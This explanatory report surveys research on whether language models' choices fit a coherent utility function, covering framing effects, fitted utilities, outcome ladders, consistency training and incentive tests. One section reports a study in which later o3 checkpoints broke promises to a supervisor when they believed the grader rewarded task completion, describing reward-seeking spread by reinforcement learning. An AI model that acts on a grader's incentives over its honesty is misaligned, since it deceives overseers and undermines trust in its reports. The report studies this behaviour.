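Preferences can change with the prompt and still be coherent if the prompt provides relevant information. In another of Sen's cases, a woman accepts an acquaintance's invitation to tea, but when he offers her a choice of tea or cocaine, she decides not to go at all. The offer of cocaine, which she doesn't want, reverses her preference between having tea and staying away, but only because she learns something about the acquaintance from it. Similarly, a model that learns that its reader is eight years old should change its mind about which of two explanations to write. The probabilities of the outcomes have changed while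 their utilities have stayed the same, and expected utility theory requires the choice to reflect the new probabilities. This justifies a change only when the information bears on the options, so it would not justify switching from one story to another after learning what day of the week it was.

Instructions need not make preferences incoherent either. A waiter who brings tea to one customer and coffee to the next does not have inconsistent preferences about drinks, because he wants each customer to get what they ordered. The order is a good reason to treat the two outcomes as different, so Broome's rule allows us to do so. We can extend this defence to roles if we understand "You are a mathematician to your core" as a request to choose as a mathematician would.

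A rewording that adds neither information nor an instruction gives the model no reason to change its choice. Under Broome's rule the options are then the same, so a reversal is a real inconsistency. The order in which a question lists two tasks is a clear example, because a task is no better for being listed first. Yet this order heavily influenced several of the models that Wang and colleagues tested.

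Other cases are harder to classify, because wording often carries information about the person who chose it. A request in technical language suggests an expert reader, and a model could reasonably respond by preferring a more difficult task. To test whether the model is making this kind of inference, an experimenter could put both wordings in the same prompt and state that they describe the same options. If it is, its preference should stop depending on which wording the question uses.

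### Testing the proposal with "You adore cheese"

If instructions are harmless, a language model may have one stable preference, which is to do what the prompt asks. Gemma's ranking of tasks would then change with the prompt for the same reason that the waiter's deliveries change with the table.

The sentence "You adore cheese" is a useful test because it contains no request. Gilg and colleagues found that placing it before pairs of tasks shifted the model's choices towards tasks about cheese, while "You hate cheese" shifted them away. To explain this as obedience, we have to assume that the model interprets the sentence as a request to act like someone who adores cheese. That assumption is plausible, and it makes the proposal informative because it predicts that "You adore lighthouses" will make the model favour tasks about lighthouses, whereas Shah's construction predicts nothing until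 the choice has been made.

The proposal is harder to defend when the prompt leaves the choice open. In the default condition, the prompt tells the model to pick one of two tasks, so picking either one would obey the prompt. Yet the model's default preferences are far from arbitrary, and the scores fitted to them barely changed when researchers repeated the whole measurement. A wish to follow the prompt cannot explain why the model favours one permitted task over another.

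A prompt can also give the model reasons both for and against a task without determining how to weigh them. Gilg and colleagues told the model, in effect, "You love cheese; you find math tedious" and offered it a maths problem about cheese. They tracked the result with a linear probe, a weighted sum of the network's internal activations, which they had trained to predict the model's preferences when there was no persona prompt. Across 48 conditions of this kind, changes in the probe's score correlated with changes in the model's choices at 0.88. They take this as evidence that the probe detects how the model itself resolves the conflict.

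Gilg and colleagues also examined whether the probe measures obedience to the persona. If it did, strengthening the signal it measures anywhere in the prompt should make the cruel persona more likely to choose a harmful task. They strengthened the signal on the words of one task and weakened it on the words of the other. The persona tended to choose the task with the strengthened signal, even when that task was the harmless one. They acknowledge that this counts only against a simple form of the obedience explanation, since every version of the experiment still contained an instruction to choose a task.

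Gemma also doesn't do everything a prompt asks. In a separate test with requests that ranged from benign to harmful, the unmodified model complied with none of the harmful ones. We could add exceptions for harmful requests, default tastes for cases where the prompt is silent, and weights for cases where it conflicts with itself. The result might still be a single utility function, in which a task's value depends on some lasting tastes and on what the prompt says, but it would no longer be a single preference for obedience. The cheese experiments suggest that such a function could predict the effect of a new prompt about a single subject. If the prompt described a whole character, the function would also need to predict how that character feels about thousands of tasks the prompt doesn't mention.

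### Framing effects in people

People's choices also change with wording. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to imagine a disease expected to kill 600 people. One group chose between a programme that would save 200 people and one with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the certain option. Another group chose between a programme under which 400 people would die and one with a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22% chose the certain option, although the programmes were the same as those offered to the first group. If the two groups were otherwise alike, at least half the participants would have chosen differently under the other wording.

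Broome's rule forbids defending these participants by treating "200 are saved" and "400 die" as different outcomes, because the same people live and die in both. A better defence is that some participants may have taken "200 people will be saved" to mean that at least 200 would be. For them, the wording would have carried information, so the two certain options would not have been equivalent.

Psychologists have concluded more broadly from effects like this one that people often construct a preference when asked for it, rather than retrieve one they already had. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found early evidence of this using two bets, one with a high chance of a small prize and the other a low chance of a large prize. Many people choose the first bet but put a higher price on the second. A plausible explanation is that pricing a bet draws attention to the size of the prize, while choosing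 between bets draws attention to the chance of winning. On this view, how the question is asked helps to create the preference, much as a prompt does in a language model.

If the strict definition excludes language models because of framing effects, it excludes most people too. One can accept this and treat the definition as an ideal that nobody meets. Otherwise, one has to allow some framing effects and say how many are too many, which raises again the interpretationists' problem of defining "mostly" coherent.

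The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez argues that some framing effects can be rational. His main example is Agamemnon, who must either sacrifice his daughter to the goddess Artemis or abandon his fleet's expedition. Agamemnon would rather follow Artemis's will than fail his ships and people, but would rather fail his ships and people than murder his daughter. He knows that following Artemis's will and murdering his daughter are the same act. No utility function over acts can represent these preferences, since it would have to rank the sacrifice both above and below abandoning the expedition. Bermúdez thinks they can still be rational because each description brings out something that matters about the act, and no neutral description would capture both.

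This defence would cover only some of the effects of wording on language models. A model might prefer a task to an alternative when the task is described as "help a small business find customers", but prefer the alternative when the same task is described as "persuade people to buy something they don't need". Each description gives a reason that bears on whether to do the task. However, Agamemnon is moved by both reasons and knows that they concern one act, while a model that sees only one description has had no chance to connect them. The defence does not cover a preference that reverses when two tasks swap places in the question, since their order gives no reason to prefer either.

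## Whether models' choices become more coherent with scale

A definition that tolerates some inconsistency needs a way to measure how inconsistent a system is. In February 2025, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues proposed a measure for language models in *Utility Engineering* and reported that a single utility function fits the choices of more capable models better. A later study that used different questions did not find the same trend. If the trend does hold and continues, prompt-dependent preferences may be a weakness of early systems, and it will be harder to argue that language models' choices fit no stable utility function.

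### Fitting utilities to 500 outcomes

Mazeika and colleagues used 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes. Some concern the model itself, such as "You receive a kayak", and others the world, such as a 10% fall in global poverty. They showed a model two outcomes, labelled A and B, and asked which implied state of the world it would prefer. The model had to answer with one letter, a forced choice that kept it from calling the options equal. They put each pair to the model 20 times, ten in each order, and recorded how often it chose each outcome.

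The 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, and the researchers used 8,965 of them to fit the utilities. They fitted provisional utilities to a random selection of pairs, then concentrated on pairs whose outcomes had similar utilities and had appeared in few comparisons.

To convert the choices into utilities, they used a Thurstonian model, named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone. It treats the utility of an outcome as something that varies from one comparison to the next. Each outcome *x* has an average utility μ(*x*) and a variance σ²(*x*), and the chooser picks whichever outcome has the higher utility at that moment. The probability of choosing *x* over *y* is then

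P(*x* ≻ *y*) = Φ( (μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*)) ),

where Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose the average utility of *x* is one unit higher than that of *y*. If both outcomes have a standard deviation of 1, the model should choose *x* about 76% of the time. If both have a standard deviation of 3, the figure drops to about 59%. The formula for Gemma's task choices was a simpler version, in which every option varies by the same amount.

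Like the scores fitted to Gemma's choices, these utilities rule out cycles by construction, so Mazeika and colleagues checked them against randomly chosen pairs left out of the fit. The utilities predicted the more frequent choice in 92.0% of these pairs for GPT-4o, compared with 50.3% for a simulated chooser that answered at random.

### How the fit changes with capability

The main experiments covered 23 models. Mazeika and colleagues found that the accuracy of the fitted utilities rose with the models' scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, with a correlation of 0.76.

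Cycles also became rarer with scale. The researchers estimated the probability that a model's preferences among three randomly chosen outcomes formed a cycle. It was below 1% in the largest models, whereas tossing a coin for each pair would produce a cycle a quarter of the time.

The larger models were also more decisive. GPT-4o gave its preferred answer 90.3% of the time on average. The random chooser's figure was 58.7%, which is above half because 20 random choices seldom split evenly.

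Transitivity and decisiveness concern only the order of outcomes, but Mazeika and colleagues also tested choices under risk. They offered lotteries such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, fitted a utility to each lottery, and compared it with the average utility of the lottery's outcomes. The two should be equal for a chooser that satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. The gap shrank as models' MMLU scores rose, with a correlation of −0.87. It also shrank when the model had to supply the probabilities itself, as in lotteries that depended on an upcoming election.

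Finally, the researchers trained linear probes to predict an outcome's utility from a network's internal activations. The probe for the smallest of three Llama models, with one billion parameters, predicted choices little better than chance. The probe for the largest, with 70 billion, did almost as well as the utilities fitted directly to the choices. This suggests that the fitted ranking corresponds to something the larger network computes when it processes an outcome, though a probe can detect information the network never uses.

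Part of this trend may come from better reading comprehension. A model that often misunderstands the question will give inconsistent answers whatever it prefers, and models with low MMLU scores are the most likely to misunderstand. If comprehension improved, a utility function would fit the model's choices better even if nothing else about the model changed.

### Answers that depend on the order of the options

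Some models chose the same letter even when the two options swapped places. GPT-4o, choosing between $3,000 and a car, answered "A" whichever of them was option A. Mazeika and colleagues pool the answers from both orders, so the pair counts as a 50–50 split.

They argue that this is the right way to count them because a model that has no option to say it is indifferent expresses indifference by always picking A. GPT-4o did choose consistently between the car and the money when they changed the sum to $1,000 or $10,000. Across many models, utilities fitted to the pooled answers also predicted held-out choices better than those fitted without pooling.

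However, one would expect both results from an ordinary bias towards the letter A. Such a bias would decide close comparisons and have no effect on lopsided ones, and pooling the two orders would cancel it. The results show a consistent ranking underneath the order effect, but they don't show whether the effect expresses indifference.

If the order effect is a bias, averaging over both orders removes a real instability before anyone measures coherence. Mazeika and colleagues report that order effects become rare in larger models, which is some evidence that stability improves. But the 92.0% figure describes GPT-4o's averaged choices, and its answer to a single question may differ from that average.

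### Whether consistent answers express values

Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in language models "in a meaningful sense". To check that the utilities did not depend on how the questions were worded or presented, they repeated the measurement on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini in seven languages, with typing errors, reworded questions and different option labels. They also placed the questions after long software engineering logs. The utilities from the different versions of the prompts correlated strongly.

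None of these variations reworded an outcome the way "400 people will die" rewords "200 people will be saved", so they do not rule out framing effects of that kind. Both models also come from one family, so the checks cannot show whether stability increases with scale.

Assigned roles made much more difference. When the researchers began the prompt with a sentence such as "You are Joe Biden", the model's utilities as Bernie Sanders and as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez correlated at 0.98, but its utilities as Sanders and as Donald Trump correlated at only 0.13. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026), preferences between countries also shifted with the context in which a model was deployed. Even if a utility function closely fits a model's choices under one prompt, a different function may therefore describe them under another.

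What the models' answers measure is also disputed. Mazeika and colleagues used the fitted utilities to calculate exchange rates between lives, and report that GPT-4o would give up roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. But their prompt presented the outcomes as observations and asked which implied a better state of the world. News that someone was rescued also implies that they had been in danger, which may be more surprising, and so worse, in one country than in another. A model could therefore prefer one piece of news to another without valuing the people involved differently.

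Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge the related limitation that the question does not specify a common baseline. A model that believes cancer has already been cured may assign little utility to "cancer has been cured", since the statement gives it no new information.

A more basic objection is that coherence is easy to achieve when a chooser scores each option separately. A program that counted the pleasant words in each description and picked the one with more would have perfectly transitive preferences. Its utilities would predict held-out pairs, and a probe would find them inside the program. Few people would say that it valued anything. One way to distinguish such a program from a system with values is to check whether the utilities affect behavior outside questionnaires. In *Do LLMs have desires*, even the prospect of saving 1,000 lives did not lead models to produce better work.

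### Ladders of better and worse outcomes

Isaacs's requirement that a utility function should predict new choices can be more or less demanding. Mazeika and colleagues predicted choices between new pairs of outcomes, but they had already used the individual outcomes to fit the function. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested whether preferences extend sensibly to new outcomes.

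Their test starts from the principle that a chooser that prefers A to B should also prefer A⁺ to B if A⁺ has more of what makes A attractive. MINT, the research lab behind the study, describes a violation of this principle as a cycle in which the model prefers A⁺ to A and A to B, but B to A⁺.

Ajayi and colleagues took outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list and discarded those with no property that could vary by degrees, such as a law that either passes or doesn't. For each remaining outcome, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote three worse versions and three better ones by changing a single property. In the example it was given, a generator goes from poor quality to excellent. This process produced 146 seven-step "ladders", which GPT-5.5 then checked. In one check, it had to put a ladder's seven shuffled steps back in exactly the intended order. The experiment used the 100 ladders that passed every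 check.

The researchers compared each step with the same 30 statements from other categories, again asking each question 20 times and reversing the order half the time. This gave a curve of seven win rates for each ladder and statement, or 3,000 curves per model. They called a curve strictly monotonic if the win rate never fell from one step to the next.

They tested 16 configurations, counting a model with and without reasoning as two. With reasoning on, a model writes out intermediate thoughts before it answers. On average, 59.5% of the curves were strictly monotonic. The share ranged from 10.1% for the base version of GLM-4.5, which has had no post-training, to 80.1% for Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning.

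The models did respond to the quality of the outcomes, and an average of 77.2% of the curves had a statistically significant upward trend. When models compared two steps of the same ladder directly, they picked the better one 97.3% of the time. Ajayi and colleagues conclude that models can tell which step is better but do not reliably apply this ranking when comparing the steps with other things.

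### What strict monotonicity measures

A curve can pass the test without showing much about the model. If the comparison statement is so attractive that the model prefers it to all seven steps, the win rate is zero throughout, and the curve passes because it never falls. This preference is not a fault in the model, since someone may reasonably prefer a cure for cancer to any generator.

Opus 4.6, the highest-scoring model, seems to have benefited because curves could count as monotonic without a significant upward trend. Ajayi and colleagues note that its average curves are remarkably flat. With reasoning, 80.1% of its curves were monotonic, but only 58.0% had a significant upward trend, the lowest proportion of any configuration. At least 22% of its curves must therefore have counted as monotonic without such a trend.

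By contrast, a small dip can make a whole curve fail, as when win rates rise from 10% to 90% but slip from 50% to 48% on the way. GLM-4.5's base version has a significant upward trend in 87.4% of its curves, yet nearly nine-tenths of them fail. Ajayi and colleagues call their test "deliberately unforgiving". They also define a resampling check for whether a curve's dips could be due to chance, but report no results from it.

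A dip in the win rate creates MINT's cycle only if the rate falls from above 50% to below it. If a model chooses A over B 90% of the time and A⁺ over B 80% of the time, the win rate dips, but the model still prefers both to B.

The Thurstonian model permits such dips. Suppose B's utility has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, A's has an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and A⁺'s has an average of 1.2 and a standard deviation of 1.5. The formula gives A an 81% chance of beating B but A⁺ only a 75% chance, because A⁺'s more variable utility falls below B's more often. A⁺ still beats A 55% of the time. A chooser whose choices fit Mazeika and colleagues' formula perfectly could therefore fail the ladder test, so the two studies' results are compatible.

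Ajayi and colleagues set the sampling temperature to 0, which makes the software choose the most likely token every time, so ten repetitions in the same order will mostly give the same answer. This reduces random dips, but 20 such trials contain much less information than 20 independent ones, so the tests for a trend probably overstate its significance.

Even with these reservations, the results count against the strict definition of an agent. A model that ranks the steps of a ladder almost perfectly should seldom do worse with a better step, but many of the models often did. The monotonicity score is still a poor basis for ranking models by coherence, because it mixes real reversals with small changes in probability and models score higher if they are indifferent to the steps.

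### Size and reasoning

The three sizes of GPT-5.4 are the closest thing in the ladder study to a test of scale:

| GPT-5.4 model | Strictly monotonic curves | Curves with a significant upward trend | Better step chosen in direct comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nano, no reasoning | 25.3% | 86.1% | 95.8% |
| Mini, no reasoning | 54.1% | 82.3% | 98.4% |
| Full size, no reasoning | 41.3% | 77.2% | 99.0% |
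| Nano, reasoning | 58.2% | 76.8% | 98.5% |
| Mini, reasoning | 74.3% | 70.0% | 99.2% |
| Full size, reasoning | 58.6% | 66.3% | 99.4% |

Monotonicity rises from GPT-5.4 Nano to Mini and then falls at full size, with or without reasoning. Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller and older model, scored 60.0%, slightly more than the full-size GPT-5.4 with reasoning. Ajayi and colleagues conclude that coherence does not follow from capability. But in direct comparisons, accuracy rises with size in both conditions. These comparisons are closer to what Mazeika and colleagues measured, so whether coherence appears to grow with scale depends partly on the test.

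Comparing three models from one family also can't separate the effect of size from other differences in training. For example, developers often train small models on the outputs of large ones (distillation), and Ajayi and colleagues suggest that this might make the smaller model more coherent than the larger one. That would explain Mini's lead, but they did not test this idea.

Reasoning had a larger effect than size. It raised the monotonicity score by 33 percentage points for Nano, 20 for Mini and 17 for the full-size model. But it lowered the proportion of curves with a significant trend by about ten points at each size, so some of the gain may come from flatter curves. Outside the GPT-5.4 family, reasoning raised the score of Opus 4.6 from 76.0% to 80.1% but lowered that of the post-trained GLM-4.5 from 79.5% to 70.7%.

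Other experiments also suggest that reasoning makes models' choices more coherent. The economist Isaiah Andrews reviews several experiments in *Revealed Rationality* (2026). In one, Tak and colleagues (2026) tested language models directly against the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and found widespread violations, but substantially fewer in models that used additional reasoning. In another, from 2023, Chen and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 a series of budgets to spend, and its choices were almost perfectly consistent, scoring above 0.997 out of 1. An early and fairly weak model could look highly coherent because the test was easy. Andrews points out that GPT-3.5 had only two goods to choose between and relatively few budgets.

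### Whether training can produce coherence

If neither size nor capability guarantees coherence, developers could try to train for it. Andrews proposes using penalties based on theorems like von Neumann and Morgenstern's. Each theorem gives a condition that choices satisfy if and only if some set of beliefs, some utility function, or both could account for them. Developers can therefore calculate how far a model's answers are from satisfying the condition and train the model to reduce that distance, without specifying which beliefs or utility function it should have.

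The simplest penalty applies to probabilities. A model states a probability *p*(*Eᵢ*) for each of several related events. An opponent then places bets *bᵢ* for or against them at those odds, with total stakes of at most 1. The penalty is the largest profit the opponent can guarantee:

L(*p*) = max over *b* of min over ω of Σ *bᵢ*(1[*Eᵢ* occurs in ω] − *p*(*Eᵢ*)),

where ω ranges over the possible states of the world, and 1[…] equals 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a model gives a 60% probability to rain tomorrow and 60% to no rain. An opponent who stakes half a unit against each gains 0.3 on the event that fails to occur and loses 0.2 on the one that occurs. The profit is 0.1 whatever the weather, so the penalty is 0.1. It is zero only if the stated probabilities are consistent with one another.

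A second penalty applies to spending. Suppose a model has $10 for fruit. When apples cost $2 and pears $1, it buys four apples and two pears. When apples cost $1 and pears $2, it buys two apples and four pears. Each time, it could have bought the other basket for $8, so its two choices imply opposite preferences. Andrews's measure is the share of the budget one must disregard to remove the contradiction, which is 20% here. His third penalty uses investments with uncertain returns to test whether one set of beliefs and one utility function together explain a model's choices.

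These penalties do not determine the model's goal. A model would incur no spending penalty whether it always spent its whole budget on apples or always spent it on weapons. Andrews presents coherence as a supplement to other training signals because a perfectly coherent model could have terrible aims.

The penalties also don't specify which choices should be consistent with each other. Andrews recommends giving the model a fixed role within each batch of questions, because it isn't clear that its answers should agree across roles. But he would include several wordings of the same problem in a batch, so that a reversal caused by rewording counts as a violation. This training would encourage the model to choose consistently across wordings within each role, while allowing its choices to differ between roles.

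Andrews has not trained a model with these penalties, but some work he cites suggests that training can improve coherence. Betz and Richardson (2023) made language models' probabilities more coherent by training the models on their own outputs. Chandak and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and is trained to favor those that score highly. They rewarded accurate forecasts, and the forecasts also became more consistent with one another, although consistency was not part of the reward.

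Training may also explain some of what looks like an effect of scale. Mazeika and colleagues found that the utilities of more capable models resemble one another more closely, and suspect the cause is overlapping training text. Ajayi and colleagues similarly suggest that failures of monotonicity occur because models reproduce disagreements in the text they learned from. Monotonicity was highest for ladders about life and species, at 89% with reasoning, and much lower for religion and personal freedom, at 43% and 39%. This comparison is weak, however, because it rests on four ladders about life and species, three about personal freedom and only one about religion.

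### How reinforcement learning spreads tendencies across settings

Reinforcement learning could also make a model's behaviour more uniform by strengthening a tendency that increases reward in many tasks. One candidate is reward-seeking, which means acting on beliefs about what the grader (the automated process that scores the model's outputs) will reward.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, examined versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. They made two copies of each version and trained them further on invented documents. For one copy, the documents described a grader that rewarded completing the task and a company leadership that wanted honesty. For the other, the documents swapped the two preferences. Both copies then faced a task that they could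 complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

Early in the run, the model broke its promise 40% of the time if the documents had described a grader that rewarded completion, and 24% if they had described one that rewarded honesty. Late in the run, the figures were 87% and 9%. The effect of the model's beliefs about the grader thus grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. Across 14 coding evaluations, later versions also sided more with the grader on matters of style, such as which quotation marks to use. The effect of documents that set other parties against each other, such as users and developers, changed comparatively little over the run.

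All these versions came from the same training run, so a difference in size can't explain the change. Højmark and colleagues expect further training to strengthen the tendency, because meeting the grader's criteria scores well in many environments.

Other researchers have tried to describe the mechanism in general terms with the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology that relates the spread of a trait to its correlation with reproductive success (*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, 2026). They replace reproductive success with reward. In a simulation with a small set of possible actions, traits that correlated positively with reward became more common and traits that correlated negatively became rarer, although the reward function stayed the same. More varied training would plausibly favour tendencies that earn reward in many kinds of task, such as reward-seeking, but the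 simulation did not test this.

Whether this makes a model more coherent depends on how we describe its options. If the options are keeping a promise and breaking it, the late version of o3 is less stable than the early one, because its choice depends far more on what it has read about the grader. But its choices have become more consistent if the options are doing what earns reward and doing something else, just as a waiter who brings customers different drinks is consistent in bringing what each one ordered. A utility function that assigned value to reward could predict the late model's behaviour from its beliefs about the grader, even on tasks where it had not yet been observed.

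Such a function might still apply only to some inputs. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model could reason about graders in tasks that resemble its training but follow simpler habits of pleasing the user in ordinary conversation. They therefore treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a specified range of inputs.

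## How far models' preferences carry over to other wordings and tasks

A utility function fitted to a model's answers describes how the model responds to one kind of question. It is more informative if it also predicts what the model chooses when someone rewords the question, moves it to another setting, or gives the model a task instead of a question. Experiments on this have had mixed results, partly because researchers have varied different things.

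### Why a choice can change

If a model picks A on one occasion and B on another, there are at least five possible reasons. Researchers can test for each one by changing a single thing and keeping the rest fixed:

| Source of variation | Test |
|---|---|
| Random sampling | Send exactly the same prompt many times |
| Order of the options | Swap the options |
| Wording | Paraphrase the question without adding information |
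| Conversation history | Ask in a new conversation, then again after other questions |
| A gap between saying and doing | Compare the model's answer with what it does when it has to act |

One test alone can mislead. Suppose a model chooses A in 60% of its answers to 100 paraphrases of a question. It might choose A with a probability of 60% under every paraphrase, or it might always choose A under 60 of them and always choose B under the other 40. The pooled answers look the same in both cases, so a Thurstonian fit would give A the same advantage. To tell the cases apart, researchers have to repeat each paraphrase several times. If *p* is the probability of choosing A under a given paraphrase and *p̄* is its average, the variance of the answers splits into two parts:

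*p̄*(1 − *p̄*) = mean of *p*(1 − *p*) + variance of *p*.

The mean of *p*(1 − *p*) is the variance due to sampling, and the variance of *p* is the variance due to wording. If *p* is 0.6 for every wording, the total variance is 0.24, all of it from sampling. If *p* is 0 for some wordings and 1 for the others, with a mean of 0.6, the total is still 0.24, but all of it comes from wording.

The researcher Daniel Paleka distinguishes strong preferences, which survive changes in wording or task, from weak ones, which exist only as averages over prompts because the model's choice flips from one prompt to the next. A model that always chooses A under 60 paraphrases of a question and always chooses B under 40 others has only a weak preference for A. An experimenter who repeated a single paraphrase a thousand times would get the same choice each time, so the preference would look strong.

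Conversation history can also make a weak preference look strong. In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han warn that each question needs a new conversation, because a model's answers are often consistent with an earlier answer in its context.

### Prices for flights, apartments and hotel rooms

Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, separated sampling noise from lasting disagreement. They gave six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, a short description of a person's preferences and asked for dollar values in two ways. In one, the models estimated the most the person would pay for an item, such as a hotel room. In the other, they were given two items with prices and estimated how much the second price would have to change to make the person indifferent between them.

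If U(*x*) is what an item is worth to the person in dollars, an offer of that item at price *p* is worth U(*x*) − *p*. For items *x* and *y* at prices *p* and *q*, the required price change should therefore be

[U(*y*) − *q*] − [U(*x*) − *p*].

Suppose a model reports that a person would pay up to $300 for one room and $380 for another, and the rooms cost $250 and $300. The second room is then the better offer by $30, so its price could rise by $30 before the person became indifferent between the two. If the model answers that the second room would have to become $20 cheaper before the person became indifferent, that answer favors the first room, while the reported values favor the second.

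Ford and colleagues asked each model 300 questions, repeating each question 15 times. They treated every answer as the sum of three parts: the value implied by the best-fitting utility function, a persistent discrepancy, and random variation. Averaging repeated answers reduces the random variation but leaves the discrepancy. They tested nine combinations of a type of item with a description of a person. For five of the models, no single utility function fitted the average answers in any of the nine combinations. For Qwen 3.6 27B, no single function fitted them in four of the nine.

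The discrepancies varied widely in size. After the best possible fit, the typical error was 1.6% to 6.1% of the price for flights and apartments, but 18.9% to 44.9% for hotels. Depending on the model, the two types of question gave significantly different results in 42% to 88% of comparisons, but clearly favoured opposite offers in only 2% to 13%. With enough repetitions, a test of exact consistency will detect even trivial errors, so the strict definition of an agent works poorly here. An interpretationist could still call the answers about flights mostly coherent.

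These answers are estimates of what someone else would pay, so a model could give inconsistent answers and still have stable preferences of its own. But the experiment shows that two ways of asking for the same quantity can give different answers even after the noise averages out, and this could also happen when researchers ask models about their own preferences. Ford and colleagues did not ask people the same questions, and people's stated willingness to pay also depends on framing.

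Some effects of context are easier to justify than others. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026), models chose between premium and ordinary options after reading a cue about the purchase. Describing the purchase as a special treat rather than a normal one raised the rate of premium choices by 248%, while paying with a gift card rather than a checking account raised it by 36%. Under Broome's rule, the treat is a good reason to choose differently because it indicates what the buyer wants from the purchase, and the method of payment is a much poorer reason. Models may therefore respond more to relevant information than to irrelevant details, although two cues are too few to establish this.

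### Dividing a pot of money

In *What Do LLMs Want?* (2026), a US Federal Reserve working paper, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues gave open-weight models a choice that affected their own imaginary payoff. In their version of the dictator game, player A offers player B a share of a pot. If B accepts, A keeps the rest, and if B refuses, A keeps everything. A selfish player would offer nothing, but most models tended to offer about half.

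The researchers described these choices with a utility function that values player A's own share and subtracts a penalty for inequality:

v(*p*) = (1 − *p*) − α · max(1 − 2*p*, 0) − β · max(2*p* − 1, 0).

α measures a player's dislike of receiving more than the other player, and β the dislike of receiving less. As long as A keeps more than half, giving away another 1% of the pot means A loses 1% but reduces the penalty by 2α%. A player therefore does best with an even split if α is above ½, and by offering nothing if it is below ½. The estimates of α were between about 1.5 and 3.7 for eight models, and about 0.17 for Llama 4 Maverick, which usually offered little. Gemma 3 always offered nothing when it had no persona, so the researchers could not estimate its parameters. They put the typical human values of α and β below ½.

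The size of the pot made almost no difference to the models' preferences, but the description of the game mattered much more. According to the researchers' regression, Mistral Small 3.1 proposed offering about 1% of the pot when it advised player A. It offered about 16% when the prompt addressed it directly as a player, and about 44% when the prompt described players A and B in the third person and then asked it to be A. An adviser has a reason to favour its client, so the low figure for advice is defensible. The difference between 16% and 44% is hard to justify, because the role, the rules and the payoffs were the same.

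Cook and colleagues also disguised the dictator game as a currency trade. A trader offers to sell a position to an institutional buyer at a discount of *p*, and if the buyer refuses, the trader sells at the full market price. The payoffs have the same structure, but the models' offers moved towards zero, and both Llama 4 models offered exactly zero.

This reversal is less clearly inconsistent. One can reasonably think that players should share a windfall but that a trader owes a financial institution no discount. Broome's rule would then let us treat the outcomes as different. The disguise also made it harder for models to recognise the game. When they explained their offers in the undisguised version, several cited research on how people play it. Their even splits may partly reflect what they had learned about these experiments rather than a preference for equality that they would apply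 elsewhere.

Everyday personas, such as a secretary in her fifties, had much less effect than the disguise, except in Gemma 3. In experiments by Gilg and colleagues, Gemma 3's preferences also shifted widely between personas.

Models were less consistent in a job-search task. Each day, a model received unemployment benefit and a wage offer, which it could accept permanently or turn down. Almost every model sometimes accepted a wage below the benefit. No degree of impatience can justify this, because staying unemployed pays more every day. Larger models made the mistake less often.

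### General principles and particular cases

Gu, Wang and Han wrote 23 general questions, with ten paraphrases of each, and matched them with concrete scenarios. They measured the difference between how often a model endorsed a principle and how often it followed that principle in the scenarios. The average difference was 0.37 for GPT-4.1 and 0.36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. For example, a model that endorsed a principle in 90% of paraphrases and followed it in 53% of scenarios would score 0.37.

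Many of these deviations are not contradictions. GPT-4.1 said it was acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, and chose to have a self-driving car swerve into one person to avoid hitting five. When swerving would kill two people, it chose not to swerve. The researchers count this as a deviation from the principle, but a person could accept one death to save five lives and still refuse to accept two.

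In another scenario, the deviation is harder to defend. As "Peter", GPT-4.1 chose a very attractive partner over one with a higher income, but as "Kate", it chose the higher income. Its explanation for Kate's choice was compatibility, with no mention of gender, the only thing the researchers had changed about the person choosing. However, the general question had asked what people prioritise in a partner, so the model's answer to it was a belief about people rather than a preference of its own.

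The study leaves out Claude 3.7 Sonnet because the model gave neutral answers to the general questions 84% of the time on average, though it did choose in the concrete scenarios. Forcing it to pick a principle might have created a preference instead of measuring one. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) argue more generally that binary forced choices measure more than genuine preferences, and that the method of asking affects the size of the gap.

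### Offering models the outcomes they prefer

A stronger test of whether a model wants an outcome is to see if it works harder to bring it about. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, ran this test on seven models, including DeepSeek V3.2, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.4 mini. They first fitted utilities to each model's choices between outcomes, using Mazeika and colleagues' method. The outcomes concerned political policies and lives saved in different countries, religions and animal species. The utilities predicted 94% of the choices left out of the fit, and they almost always rose with the number of lives saved.

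The models then wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals and reports on technical incidents, and translated passages from Chinese. The prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's text won. For each comparison, a model did the same kind of task twice, once for an outcome from the top third of its ranking and once for an outcome from the bottom third. Three other models judged the texts without knowing which outcome each was written for.

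If the fitted utilities reflected something the models wanted, the texts written for preferred outcomes should have been better. The judges chose them in 51.2% of the comparisons that did not end in a tie, which is indistinguishable from chance. Other changes to the prompt did affect quality:

| Text whose win rate is shown | Compared with | Win rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written for a preferred outcome | Written for a low-ranked outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
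| Written after an appeal for maximum effort | Written without the appeal | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| Written as a "world-class" writer or translator | Written as a "skilled" one | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Written for a harmful outcome | Written with no outcome at stake | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

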